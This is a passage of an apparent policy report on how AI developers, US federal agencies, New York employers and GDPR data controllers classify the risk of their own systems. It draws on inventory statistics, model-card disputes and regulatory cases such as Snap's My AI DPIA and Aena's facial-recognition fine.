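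The critics have the stronger argument on timing, because readers need the model card when the public starts using the model, whatever the company calls the release. But Google may have used the "experimental" label sincerely, since it had applied the same label to earlier Gemini versions that it was still changing.

### Disputes over capability thresholds

Many large developers have safety frameworks that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain capability, such as the ability to help with serious cyberattacks. The developer decides whether its model has reached that threshold, so this is another form of self-classification.

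OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released on 5 February 2026, led to a dispute over the wording of OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework therefore required safeguards in case the model acted against its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue goals over long periods without help. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

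The dispute has legal weight because, according to a California Legislature analysis, SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, and comply with" its framework. The Midas Project therefore alleged that OpenAI had broken the law, while OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. OpenAI's admission of ambiguity helps explain the disagreement, but a developer that can resolve an ambiguity in its own favour after testing a model has less reason to write clearly beforehand.

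Another disagreement that month concerned the evidence for Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Because the model had nearly saturated the automated tests, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace such a researcher. Critics, including the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, objected to basing such an important decision on the opinions of a few staff. To its credit, Anthropic published the survey and acknowledged that ruling out the threshold was becoming harder. But the employees' opinions are weak evidence, even if they know the model well, because their employer benefits from the conclusion.

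Developers sometimes choose the stricter class. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 without establishing that the model needed them, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent in July. These decisions are evidence that self-classification does not always favour the company, although a reputation for caution also has commercial value.

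### What model cards leave out

The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, led by researchers at Stanford University, scored 13 companies on their public disclosures. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may be due to new questions and newly included companies. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute and the effects of their models after release. The missing compute figures matter most for classification, because without them nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation above.

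Gaps are also common in products built on these models. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026, examined 30 AI agents and found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of them. Some of their developers may have relied on tests of the underlying model, which would not cover what the agent can do once it has access to a customer's email or files.

Scores depend heavily on what researchers choose to measure. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) used an automated method to score the documentation of 50 models, giving safety information the most weight. It placed xAI among the best developers, at roughly 80%, whereas the Stanford-led index gave the company 14 out of 100. The *Atlas* also examined documents for five leading models and 100 model cards on Hugging Face, and found 947 different section headings. Because formats vary so much, a reader may not notice that a section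 is missing.

A company that omits information may be trying to steer its model into a lighter class, but it may also be protecting trade secrets, fearing a copyright lawsuit or publishing in a hurry, or it may never have run the test. None of these studies can distinguish between these reasons, because they examine only published documents. Better evidence of motive would be an internal draft in which someone deleted the mention of a training stage after learning that it took total compute above 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

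The AI Office can now ask for such records. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also announced a secure channel for whistleblowers, who may be the only people outside management to have seen both the draft and the published card.

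## What happened where organisations classified their own AI systems

Companies seldom publish the decision that puts an AI system in a lighter class. US federal agencies have to, so their records are the most direct evidence of how organisations classify their own AI systems. Once a year, most agencies list the AI they use and mark which uses are "high-impact". They also mark uses in a sensitive category that they have decided are not high-impact. Unlike a software company, an agency is classifying its own use of a tool, with no sale at stake and no fine for a wrong answer. Both still have a motive to choose a lighter class, because it means less work.

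### The test for a high-impact use

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies are run, set the rules in memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). A use is high-impact if the AI's output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, health, or access to housing and jobs.

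An agency must test a high-impact use before deploying it, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who operate it and offer human review or an appeal where appropriate. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to do this or stop using the tool. Small, short pilots are exempt, and an agency's Chief AI Officer can waive requirements for a particular tool.

OMB also presumes 15 categories of use to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, assessing the risk posed by foreign nationals, deciding on benefits and screening applicants for federal jobs. An agency can rebut the presumption without outside approval. An official notifies the Chief AI Officer of the determination in writing, the officer gives it to OMB if asked, and the agency publishes a summary with its reasons.

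The classification then depends largely on the phrase "a principal basis", which OMB does not define. The "a" suggests that one decision can have several principal bases. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*, an early 2025 analysis of the similar test in the previous administration's memo, concluded that the output needs to be only an important factor in the decision, not the predominant one. OMB adds that a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so an agency cannot rebut the presumption just by pointing to a reviewer. But OMB also accepts that AI can be part of a sensitive process without being a principal basis for the outcome. The EU's exemption similarly depends on whether the system materially influences a decision.

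The presumption is weaker than it looks because OMB applies it only to AI "that serves as a principal basis for an agency decision or action" in the listed categories. Read literally, this wording requires a use to meet the hardest part of the test before OMB presumes that it meets the whole test. The list identifies which decisions are sensitive, but the agency still judges how much the AI contributes to them.

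Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told the government technology news site FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would leave agencies less to argue about, but it would also cover many tools that only format or retrieve documents, so agencies would need another way to exclude harmless ones.

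### What the agencies reported

The 2025 inventory covers 41 agencies. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register rebuilt from OMB's machine-readable file, lists 3,611 uses. Agencies marked 445 of them as high-impact and another 110 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, or about one for every four they accepted as high-impact. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* gives the same totals for all uses and for high-impact ones.

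The share varies enormously between agencies.

| Agency | All uses | High-impact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Homeland Security (DHS) | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
| Health and Human Services (HHS) | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |
| All 41 agencies | 3,611 | 445 | 12% |

A low share does not prove misclassification, because agencies do different work. NASA told FedScoop that most of its AI was still in research, and that it had examined three potentially high-impact uses in detail before deciding they did not meet the criteria. HHS's low share is harder to explain. According to *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study of three years of inventories by the think tank Brookings, 89 of HHS's uses support health and medical services, compared with 166 at Veterans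 Affairs. Some gap is expected, because Veterans Affairs runs hospitals while HHS does a great deal of research. But it is surprising that a department with 89 health uses and large welfare programmes found only two high-impact uses of any kind.

Among the agencies with published counts, DHS rebutted the presumption most often. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that the department's January 2026 inventory had 51 active high-impact uses and 46 that were presumed high-impact but that DHS declared were not. For most of the 46, DHS argued that the tool only supports a decision. Under the rules that preceded the current memo, DHS (2024) identified 39 uses that affected rights or safety and determined that 27 others presumed to do so did not.

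Brookings also compared the inventories over time, which comes closer to measuring reclassification. It matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories by agency and name. Of those marked as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 175 (85%) became high-impact in 2025 and 32 moved to a lighter class. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, including tools that sort threats reported to FBI field offices. In more than half of the downgrades, the agency's reason was that the AI did not form the principal basis for a decision. Eight uses moved into the stricter class.

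Most agencies kept their earlier classifications, which is evidence against wholesale evasion. Downgrades outnumbered upgrades by four to one, but the rules had also changed. Brookings contrasts the old phrase "control or significantly influence" with the new "principal basis", a change that could alter the classification of a borderline use even if nobody reworded its description. Brookings slightly overstates the difference, though, because the 2024 definition quoted by Just Security already contained the words "a principal basis".

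A more serious weakness is that matching by name misses any use whose name changed between the two years, and redescribed uses are more likely than others to have been renamed. Stable identifiers would solve this, but OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies remove the identifier column from their public files. The 85% may therefore overstate how stable the classifications were, and nobody outside government can easily tell by how much.

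### What the justifications argue

The reasons agencies give are short. One of the fullest concerns ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used since June 2025. DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, the inventory entry, describes a system that extracts addresses from criminal records and warrants. It produces "enriched leads", which officers review before deciding which ones to act on. DHS presumed the tool to be high-impact and then determined that it was not, for three reasons:

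- The AI's output is limited to address data in a standard format.
- Officers review and validate the output before they act.
- Enforcement decisions rest on the full investigation, including human analysis.

The point about address data is the strongest. Copying an address from a warrant into a database involves less judgement than scoring a person, but a wrong address could send officers to somebody else's home. The point about human review is weaker, because OMB's test applies with or without human oversight. An auditor could check whether decisions really rest on a full investigation by reading case files and seeing how often officers corrected or rejected a lead.

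DHS also changes its standard within the entry, first denying that the output is "a principal basis" for decisions and later denying that it is "a primary basis". The second denial is easier to defend, because an address can be one of several principal bases for an arrest without being the primary one. The change may be a loose synonym rather than a deliberate choice, and the entry doesn't show which.

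Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest* discusses ELITE among targeting systems that guide enforcement by estimating where people might be. If ELITE produces such estimates, "normalized address data" is an incomplete description of its output. An inspector could settle this by looking at what officers see on the screen.

Other DHS entries show how unevenly officials apply the test. *Open Source and Social Media Analysis* covers a tool that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) uses to look for security threats. DHS classes it as high-impact, even though officers check its results by hand and do not use them as the sole basis for action. This is correct, because the test does not require an output to be the sole basis. Officers also check ELITE's results, but DHS classed ELITE as not high-impact.

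DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* uses a language model to summarise tips from the public and help staff act faster on those recommended for urgent categories. DHS labels the tool "not high-impact" and records no presumption that it is high-impact. The label may be right, because sorting tips is not among the law enforcement tasks on OMB's list, but the order in which staff read tips can affect whom they investigate.

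Under the 2024 rules, Just Security found the same reliance on human review. DHS had decided that a CBP system that distinguishes people, animals and vehicles at the border did not affect rights, because an agent reviews the output before acting. Just Security objected that the tool's purpose is to start a series of events that can end in detention. DHS's position is easier to defend for a tool that only reports movement than for one that also identifies or ranks the people it sees.

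Strategic drafting could produce such a record, but so could many officials interpreting "principal" differently as they filled in forms. In early 2024, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, found that DHS did not verify whether it had characterised each use correctly. An agency trying to avoid the rules everywhere would probably not have left the social media tool in the strict class.

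### Three tools at Health and Human Services

HHS has drawn the most suspicion. According to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*, the department had not yet deployed either of its two high-impact uses, and it declared that another 13 uses presumed to be high-impact were not. In 2024 it had marked four uses as affecting rights or safety. None of those four was listed as high-impact in 2025, although one may no longer have been in the inventory.

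That one dealt with "notices of concern", the forms that staff and others use to report worries about the safety of children released from the care of the Office of Refugee Resettlement. The office was receiving hundreds a day and had a backlog. Under HHS's 2024 entry, *Triaging Notice of Concern Submissions*, the AI would turn the text of each notice into structured fields and recommend which notices were most critical so that staff could read them first. HHS marked this use as safety-impacting.

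The 2025 inventory has no entry with that title, but it has one called "Structuring Notice of Concern Data", for an AI tool that extracts data from the same forms and checks whether they are complete. The entry does not mention prioritising. HHS presumed the use to be high-impact but determined that it was not, because the tool was "narrowly focused" on extracting and validating data.

HHS's *Structuring and Validating Completeness of Case Data Information*, also from 2024, describes the other tool for the refugee office. The software reads what border officials send about children separated from their parents, makes it searchable and highlights missing details. Staff do the final review. HHS marked the tool as safety-impacting and wrote that the data would help in placing children. A year later, HHS kept the title but declared the tool not high-impact, again describing it as narrowly focused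 on extraction.

FedScoop also reports on a plan to use AI to review essays by applicants for health service scholarships and "do the first cut at scoring". HHS had marked this use in 2024, but in 2025 did not even record it as presumed high-impact.

None of the three tools clearly meets all four conditions for strategic drafting.

| Use | Description changed? | Class changed? | Function unchanged? | Evidence of intent? |
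|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices of concern | Yes, if both entries describe one tool | Yes, on the same condition | Unknown | None published |
| Family separation data | Slightly | Yes | Apparently | None published |
| Scholarship essays | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | None published |

The notices case looks most like strategic drafting, because the feature that made the tool sensitive disappeared from the description as the tool's risk class became lighter. But HHS may have dropped the ranking feature itself, since it was still developing the tool in 2024 and teams often cut features before launch. If so, HHS honestly narrowed the tool, and the rules worked as they should. Alternatively, the software may still order the notices, or staff may sort them by one of the extracted fields, such as a category for abuse. The backlog gave staff a reason to want the notices ordered, but it doesn't show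 that they used the AI to do it.

Both 2024 entries cite the same contract number and Palantir system, so investigators might be able to tell from the work orders under that contract whether anyone cancelled the ranking feature. A demonstration of the current software with a few invented notices would show whether it still ranks them.

The family separation tool's function and most of its description seem to have stayed the same. HHS mainly changed its judgement about whether the output is a principal basis for a decision. That could be a correction of an overcautious label, since the tool reformats information that staff then check, or a convenient reading of a vague test. The scholarship tool fits strategic drafting least well. Even if HHS misclassified it, "the first cut at scoring" is a candid description of a task that influences who gets money for education.

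Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, asked whether HHS had made a "faithful" or an "opportunistic" reading of the definition, and complained that its justifications were only two sentences long. HHS did not answer FedScoop's questions. When HHS issued its *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) that September, it still expected to develop "clear metrics" for judging whether a use was high-impact. The inventories were due at OMB by 22 December, so HHS officials may well have classified hundreds of uses before agreeing how to do it. That would make inconsistent results likely even if everyone acted in good faith.

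### Changes around the compliance deadline

An agency whose high-impact tool did not meet the requirements by 3 April 2026 could finish the compliance work, stop using the tool, obtain a waiver or decide that the tool was not high-impact. Several agencies edited their inventories around that date. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that most added detail, while some removed the high-impact label from some uses. The timing is consistent with agencies removing labels to avoid the requirements, but they also had to update their inventories for the deadline, so an honest review would have led to changes at the same time.

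DHS published its revised AI inventory in July, months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that CBP moved "Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity", an identity tool for travellers, out of the high-impact class without giving a reason, and deleted what it had written about managing the risks. DHS also downgraded its use of a consular database, which officers search with facial recognition to detect visa fraud, saying that the tool is an advanced search function whose outputs are not a principal basis for any decision. It moved an airport screening tool called "Answer Engine" into the high-impact class.

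ICE moved its licence plate reader from deployment back to "pilot" and removed the risk information, although DHS had listed the reader as operational since September 2025. A pilot is exempt from the minimum practices only if it is limited in scale and duration, so the new label would be wrong if officers were still using the reader as widely as before. Usage logs from before and after the change would show whether they were. ICE also retired two high-impact tools, one that scored how likely migrants were to abscond and one that screened job applicants' CVs. A retired tool needs no exemption, and the rules may have had their intended effect here.

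The deletion of the risk information may have been routine. OMB's reporting guidance requires agencies to answer questions about safeguards only for deployed high-impact uses, so an agency may remove the answers when it drops the high-impact label. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology objected to the result and told FedScoop that "the file gets thinner" as soon as DHS lowers its estimate of a system's risk. The public inventory then lacks the evidence readers need to judge the downgrade.

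It is also unclear how much agencies gained by downgrading. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Many agencies kept the stricter label and left fields blank, apparently without consequences, so an official who only wanted to avoid the work had little need to argue about "a principal basis". But the blanks were visible, and an agency that expected OMB or a journalist to ask about them might have preferred to remove the label.

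### New York City's hiring law

The federal record contains traces of each decision to rebut the presumption, but New York City's Local Law 144 leaves no trace of an employer's decision that the law does not cover its tool. Under the law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool every year for race and gender bias, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law covers a tool only if the employer uses its score, classification or recommendation to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions.

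The city's rules define that phrase narrowly. It applies if the employer:

- relies on the output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule conclusions reached from other factors, including human judgement

An employer that gives a CV-ranking score 30% of the weight, work experience 30% and an interview 40% is therefore outside the definition, provided it never uses the score to overrule the other two. Yet if recruiters interview only the 20 applicants with the highest scores, they reject everyone else on the score alone. An employer can also write down weights that its recruiters do not follow. The employer itself decides whether the law applies, and if it concludes that the law does not, it has nothing to publish or file.

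In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied employers that decided for themselves whether their tools were in scope. The study had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit, but a missing report could not be counted as a breach, because the employer may have judged its tool to be out of scope. The researchers called this problem "null compliance".

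An employer's website doesn't show why a report is missing, and there are at least four possible reasons. The employer may not use such a tool, or it may use one in a way that really is outside the definition. It may have described its process so as to stay outside the definition, while recruiters follow the score in practice. Or it may know that the law applies and ignore it.

The compliance rate therefore depends on how many of the 391 employers used a tool within the definition, which nobody knows. If 20 did, the 18 reports would mean 90% compliance, but if 200 did, they would mean 9%. A larger sample of websites would make the count of reports more precise but would not narrow that range, because it would not show how many employers should have published one.

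The same problem affects the results that employers do publish. Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most often selected group, and American employment lawyers commonly treat a figure below 0.8 as a warning sign. The tools may be reasonably fair, but an employer that sees a bad result can also reconsider whether its tool "substantially assists" anyone, decide that it does not, and leave the audit unpublished. Wright and colleagues suggest that this discretion may explain the pattern, though published audits alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

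*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick and colleagues, 2025) examined published audits more closely. Such work can show how informative the audits are. This matters because the city lets some employers rely on data pooled from several companies that use the same tool, so an applicant may be reading about a vendor's customers in general rather than the employer they are applying to. But published audits come only from employers that accepted that the law applied or published voluntarily, so they cannot show how many others decided the law did not cover them.

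The city's own enforcement did little to fill the gap. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how the city's consumer and worker protection department had enforced the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These were not proven breaches, and several could concern one company, so the figures do not give a precise detection rate. They do show that the department's failure to find a problem was weak evidence that a company was complying.

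To tell the four situations apart, an investigator needs evidence from inside the hiring process, such as the vendor's contract, the weights in the software and a record of which applications recruiters opened. The federal inventories give an investigator a place to start. A reader who distrusts HHS can find the 13 uses that it presumed to be high-impact and then declared not to be, and ask about each one. A job applicant in New York who finds no audit on an employer's website does not know whether there is a tool to ask about.

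## Evidence from data protection impact assessments

European data protection law has relied on self-classification since 2018, so it offers a longer record of the practice than any AI law. Under the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data judges whether its plans are "likely to result in a high risk" to people. If they are, Article 35 requires it to write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it starts. An employer that buys a CV-ranking tool usually decides how to use the applicants' data, so the employer, as deployer, rates the risk instead of the tool's provider.

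### Two decisions about high risk

The organisation first screens its plans to decide whether it needs a DPIA. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, tells organisations to consider both the likelihood and the severity of any harm, so an organisation can avoid a DPIA by arguing that harm is unlikely or would be slight. An employer might note that its hiring tool "helps to organise applications" and that recruiters make every decision, so nobody is likely to lose a job because of the software. Whether that is true depends on how the recruiters use the tool's output.

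Thomas Helbing's *Data Protection Impact Assessment*, a lawyer's guide, says that an organisation must record the outcome of its screening even if it concludes that it needs no DPIA. A regulator can then ask for the reasons, whereas a provider that decides its AI system falls outside the AI Act's listed uses may have no written record of that decision. But Helbing derives this duty from the GDPR's general principle of accountability, and the GDPR does not prescribe what the record must contain.

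The second decision comes at the end of a full DPIA. The organisation has to describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to people and set out measures to reduce them. It then rates the risk that remains. If that risk is high, Article 36 requires the organisation to consult the regulator before the processing starts. The regulator has eight weeks to give written advice and can take another six in complex cases. An organisation that wants to launch soon therefore has a reason to rate the remaining risk as medium rather than high.

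Regulators apply Article 36 to the risk that remains after safeguards, so the duty to consult them depends on the organisation's opinion of its own safeguards. The article refers to a risk that would be high "in the absence of measures" by the organisation to reduce it, which might instead mean the risk before any safeguards. The regulators' reading keeps the number of consultations manageable, because under the other one organisations would have to consult about nearly everything they assessed.

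### Why reliable figures are scarce

The GDPR does not require organisations to publish their DPIAs or report how many they write, so it is hard to measure how common or how good they are. Researchers can collect published DPIAs, but organisations are more likely to publish the ones they are proud of. Researchers can also request unpublished ones from public bodies, with mixed success. In July 2022 Aena, Spain's airport operator, refused a request for the DPIA of its facial recognition project and any related consultation with the regulator. According to the Consejo de Transparencia y Buen Gobierno (2023), Spain's transparency council, Aena relied on exceptions in the transparency law, which protect interests such as commercial confidentiality.

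A regulator knows how many organisations consult it, but not how many should have. If ten consult it in a year, the others may all have reduced their risks to an acceptable level, or many may have rated them too low. New York's hiring law has the same problem, since a count of published audits doesn't show how many employers failed to publish one unless the number the law covers is known.

The most detailed evidence comes from cases where a regulator or court obtained the document itself. These cases are unrepresentative, because authorities tend to investigate when they already suspect a problem.

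### Police facial recognition in South Wales

South Wales Police used facial recognition cameras to search passing crowds for people on watchlists. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged this in court. The police had written a DPIA, as UK law requires police forces to do under rules similar to Article 35. *Key points from the Bridges facial recognition appeal*, a post on the legal blog Panopticon, reports that the lower court found the police's documents only just adequate.

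The Court of Appeal reversed that finding in August 2020. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Court of Appeal decides partially in favour of Bridges*, the DPIA was inadequate because the police had assumed that they were not infringing the right to private life, when the judges held that they were. The Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020) explains that the rules did not make clear whom officers could put on a watchlist or where they could use the cameras. Because the police assumed that these rules were good enough, they could not properly assess the risks the rules created.

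A provider can make a similar mistake in an exemption assessment. If it assumes at the start that its tool does not influence hiring decisions, it may write the rest carefully and still miss the main risk. But the police do not seem to have chosen their assumption to avoid work. They had accepted that they needed a DPIA, and the lower court had agreed that their use of the cameras was lawful. Two courts also reached opposite conclusions about the same DPIA, so the first person who checks an inadequate assessment may not see that it is inadequate.

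The Court of Appeal also found that the police had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, although there was no clear evidence that it was. An organisation can keep its risk rating low by not investigating risks such as this kind of bias.

### Snap's rating for teenagers

The ICO's investigation of Snap, which runs the messaging app Snapchat, dealt directly with a final risk rating. Snap launched My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, for paying subscribers on 27 February 2023 and for all UK users on 19 April. According to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), more than a third of the chatbot's daily users before the wider launch were aged 13 to 17.

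Snap wrote four versions of its DPIA between 24 February and 26 May. In each one it rated harm to teenagers as "probable" and "significant", and marked the remaining risk as "high" and "accepted". It did not formally consult the ICO under Article 36, although it had asked for a meeting in March and put My AI on the draft agenda. When the ICO later asked informally for the DPIA, Snap declined because the DPIA was a "live document". The ICO obtained complete copies of all four versions only after issuing a formal notice.

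In October 2023 the ICO provisionally found that Snap had breached both articles. It proposed to order Snap to stop processing UK users' data for My AI until the company had an adequate DPIA. Snap replied that the "high" rating was a mistake. In a signed witness statement, a senior executive said the company had concluded at meetings just before the launch that its safeguards reduced the risk to "medium". According to the executive, staff then recorded the wrong rating and repeated it in later versions without noticing.

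The ICO remarked that Snap had repeated an important error four times despite calling its process "careful, thorough and rigorous", but it accepted the explanation. A fifth version, dated 22 November, recorded no remaining high risks, so Snap had no duty to consult about it either.

Two of the four signs of strategic drafting are present, because the description changed and a duty disappeared with it. On Snap's account, the main safeguards dated from February, so the chatbot itself may have changed little. The comparison fails on intent, because a company that wanted to avoid the regulator would hardly have written "high" in the first place. Snap did have a motive, though, since it finished the first version on a Friday and launched on the Monday, and a consultation begun that Friday could have lasted until 21 April, after both launches.

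If Snap had written "medium" from the start, the ICO would have had no high rating to question under Article 36. It could still have criticised the quality of the DPIA. It had provisionally found, for example, that the early versions did not adequately explain how Snap used personal data for advertising, or why it had removed an in-app warning against sharing confidential information.

The outcome on Article 36 is debatable. The duty to consult applies where a DPIA "indicates" a high risk, and four versions of Snap's DPIA did. The ICO accepted Snap's account of what it had concluded, which avoided punishing a recording error but also let a company's later explanation override its own documents. Dated notes from the February meetings would support that explanation better than a statement prepared after the regulator had threatened an order.

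The ICO approved the fifth version of Snap's data protection impact assessment (DPIA) because its description and analysis had "significantly greater depth". More detail makes a DPIA easier to check but does not prove the safeguards work. An inspector could test them by talking to Snap's chatbot through an account registered to a 14-year-old.

### Two Spanish cases from 2025

Aena refused to release its DPIA, but the AEPD, Spain's data protection regulator, still obtained it. In November 2025 the AEPD fined Aena €10,043,002 over its use of facial recognition at boarding (Majorca Daily Bulletin, *Data Protection Agency fines Spain airport authority €10 million*, 2025). The consultancy BDO lists 325 AEPD cases that ended in a fine that year, and Aena's was the largest.

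According to the law firm CMS, Aena had provided a DPIA, but the document did not show that the processing was necessary and proportionate. To show that, Aena would have had to explain, for instance, why ordinary boarding passes and identity checks were not enough. The Olive Press (2025) reports, less precisely, that Aena had introduced the system without a DPIA. The AEPD also suspended the biometric processing until Aena had a valid assessment.

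The Olive Press reports that, according to the AEPD, Aena knew the risk was high and had consulted the regulator twice. Aena had therefore not hidden the risk, but its justification was inadequate. Aena (2025) disputed the decision, described the DPIA as a formal obligation, called the fine disproportionate, announced an appeal and said that no passenger data had leaked. The absence of a leak is a fair point about the size of the fine, but it does not show that the DPIA was adequate, because a DPIA is meant to examine risks before any harm occurs.

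Consulting the regulator can also go well for an organisation that admits to a high risk. In its *Consulta Previa* of July 2025, the AEPD replied to a consultation about biometric access control at the premises of the Guardia Civil, one of Spain's national police forces. According to *Nuevo informe jurídico de la AEPD sobre el uso de biometría* (2025), a briefing by the law firm ECIJA, the AEPD accepted the use of biometric data in this case, which could mark a turning point in its approach to such systems. The possibility of a useful answer gives honest organisations some reason to consult.

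### Lists of processing that always needs an assessment

Regulators restrict the screening decision by publishing lists of processing that requires a DPIA, as Article 35 obliges every national authority to do. The article itself requires a DPIA for three kinds of processing, including systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects.

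If an activity is on a list, the organisation cannot avoid a DPIA by arguing that harm is unlikely. It can only argue that its activity does not match the entry, which is a narrower claim and easier to check. For example, an employer would struggle to deny that its software scores applicants if recruiters see a score beside each name.

The lists are still open to interpretation because terms such as "large scale" have no fixed threshold in the GDPR. They also do not prevent an organisation from writing a poor DPIA or rating the remaining risk too low. South Wales Police, Snap and Aena had all written DPIAs, so a better list would have made little difference to them.

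Authorities may also list processing that needs no DPIA. This spares organisations unnecessary paperwork, but it also gives them a description to match, much as the four conditions in Article 6(3) do for AI providers.

### What the proposed GDPR reform would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, the package that also produced the 2026 changes to the AI Act. The legal news site Lexgo reports that a single EU framework would replace the national lists. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, would prepare the framework and the Commission would adopt it. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the proposal includes lists of processing that does and does not need a DPIA, and a common template and method.

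In a press release, the EU's data protection regulators (EDPB and EDPS, 2026) counted common templates and lists among the "steps in the right direction". According to Lexgo, they want the EDPB, rather than the Commission, to have the final say. A single list would stop an organisation from getting different answers in different countries for the same processing. A common template would make a missing section easier to spot, but it would not make the risk ratings more accurate.

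The reform would also require organisations to report a data breach to the regulator only if it is likely to result in a high risk, and would give them 96 hours to do so instead of 72 (Clifford Chance, 2026). At present, they have to report a breach unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. The regulators support this change because it would reduce administrative work. But it would give organisations another reason to choose a low rating, and regulators would hear about fewer of the borderline cases in which they might disagree with the rating.

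None of this is law yet. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) reports that the member states agreed on their position in October 2026 and that negotiations can start once the European Parliament has settled its own.

### Weak assessments and deliberate under-rating

These cases are good evidence that organisations write weak DPIAs, but none of them shows that an organisation lowered a rating on purpose. Deliberate under-rating may be rare, since many organisations have little to hide and a consultation is not very burdensome. It is also much harder to detect than weak drafting. A reader can see that a DPIA contains no argument about necessity, but cannot tell from a "medium" rating whether the organisation believed it. An organisation that chooses "medium" does not have to hold a consultation, so the regulator has less reason to ask for the document.

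There is even less evidence about screening. In every case here, the organisation had accepted that it needed a DPIA, so the cases cannot show how often others wrongly decide they do not need one.

Organisations may hold better evidence of intent in their own files. The GDPR requires them to seek advice on a DPIA from their data protection officer, if they have one. If the officer advised in writing that the risk was high, and the organisation's final rating was "medium" with no new safeguard, the change would be hard to explain as carelessness.

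### What applies to AI classification

Market surveillance authorities can insist on seeing every version of an assessment, as the ICO did. If the ICO had read only Snap's fifth DPIA, it would not have known that the company had recorded a high risk four times. Similarly, an earlier draft of a provider's exemption assessment might describe a function that is missing from the final text.

DPIAs can also help test an AI system's classification, because an organisation other than the provider often writes them. Suppose an employer writes in its DPIA that a hiring tool ranks applicants, while the provider claims the tool is exempt because it only prepares files. Either one of them is wrong, or the employer is using the tool for something the provider did not intend.

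Penalties are less comparable. An inadequate DPIA is itself a breach of the GDPR, so the AEPD could fine Aena without showing that the company had tried to evade anything. The Commission ties the AI Act's penalties for misclassification to an intention to circumvent the rules, and the data protection cases suggest that authorities will find that intention hard to prove.

Rewording also has different legal effects under the GDPR and the AI Act. The GDPR duty to write a DPIA depends on what an organisation plans to do with people's data, so a milder description does not remove the duty. Under the AI Act, rewording can sometimes change which risk class is correct, and the data protection cases offer no guidance on that problem.

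Even if researchers measured how often DPIAs understate risk, that rate could not be applied to AI systems, because the incentives and disclosure rules differ. A high rating under Article 36 of the GDPR leads to a consultation and perhaps some weeks of delay, whereas a high-risk classification under the AI Act brings a conformity assessment and duties that last as long as the product is on sale. AI providers therefore have a stronger incentive to choose the lower classification. However, a provider that claims the AI Act's Article 6(3) exemption usually has to record the claim in a public register, while an organisation that rates its remaining risk as "medium" in a DPIA can keep the whole assessment private.

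## Evidence from medical device classification

In medical device law, unlike data protection law, a milder description can exempt a product from the rules entirely, because the manufacturer's stated purpose determines both whether the product is a medical device and how strictly authorities regulate it. Device law is the AI Act's closest precedent because the Act took its definition of intended purpose from it.

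### How the EU classifies medical software

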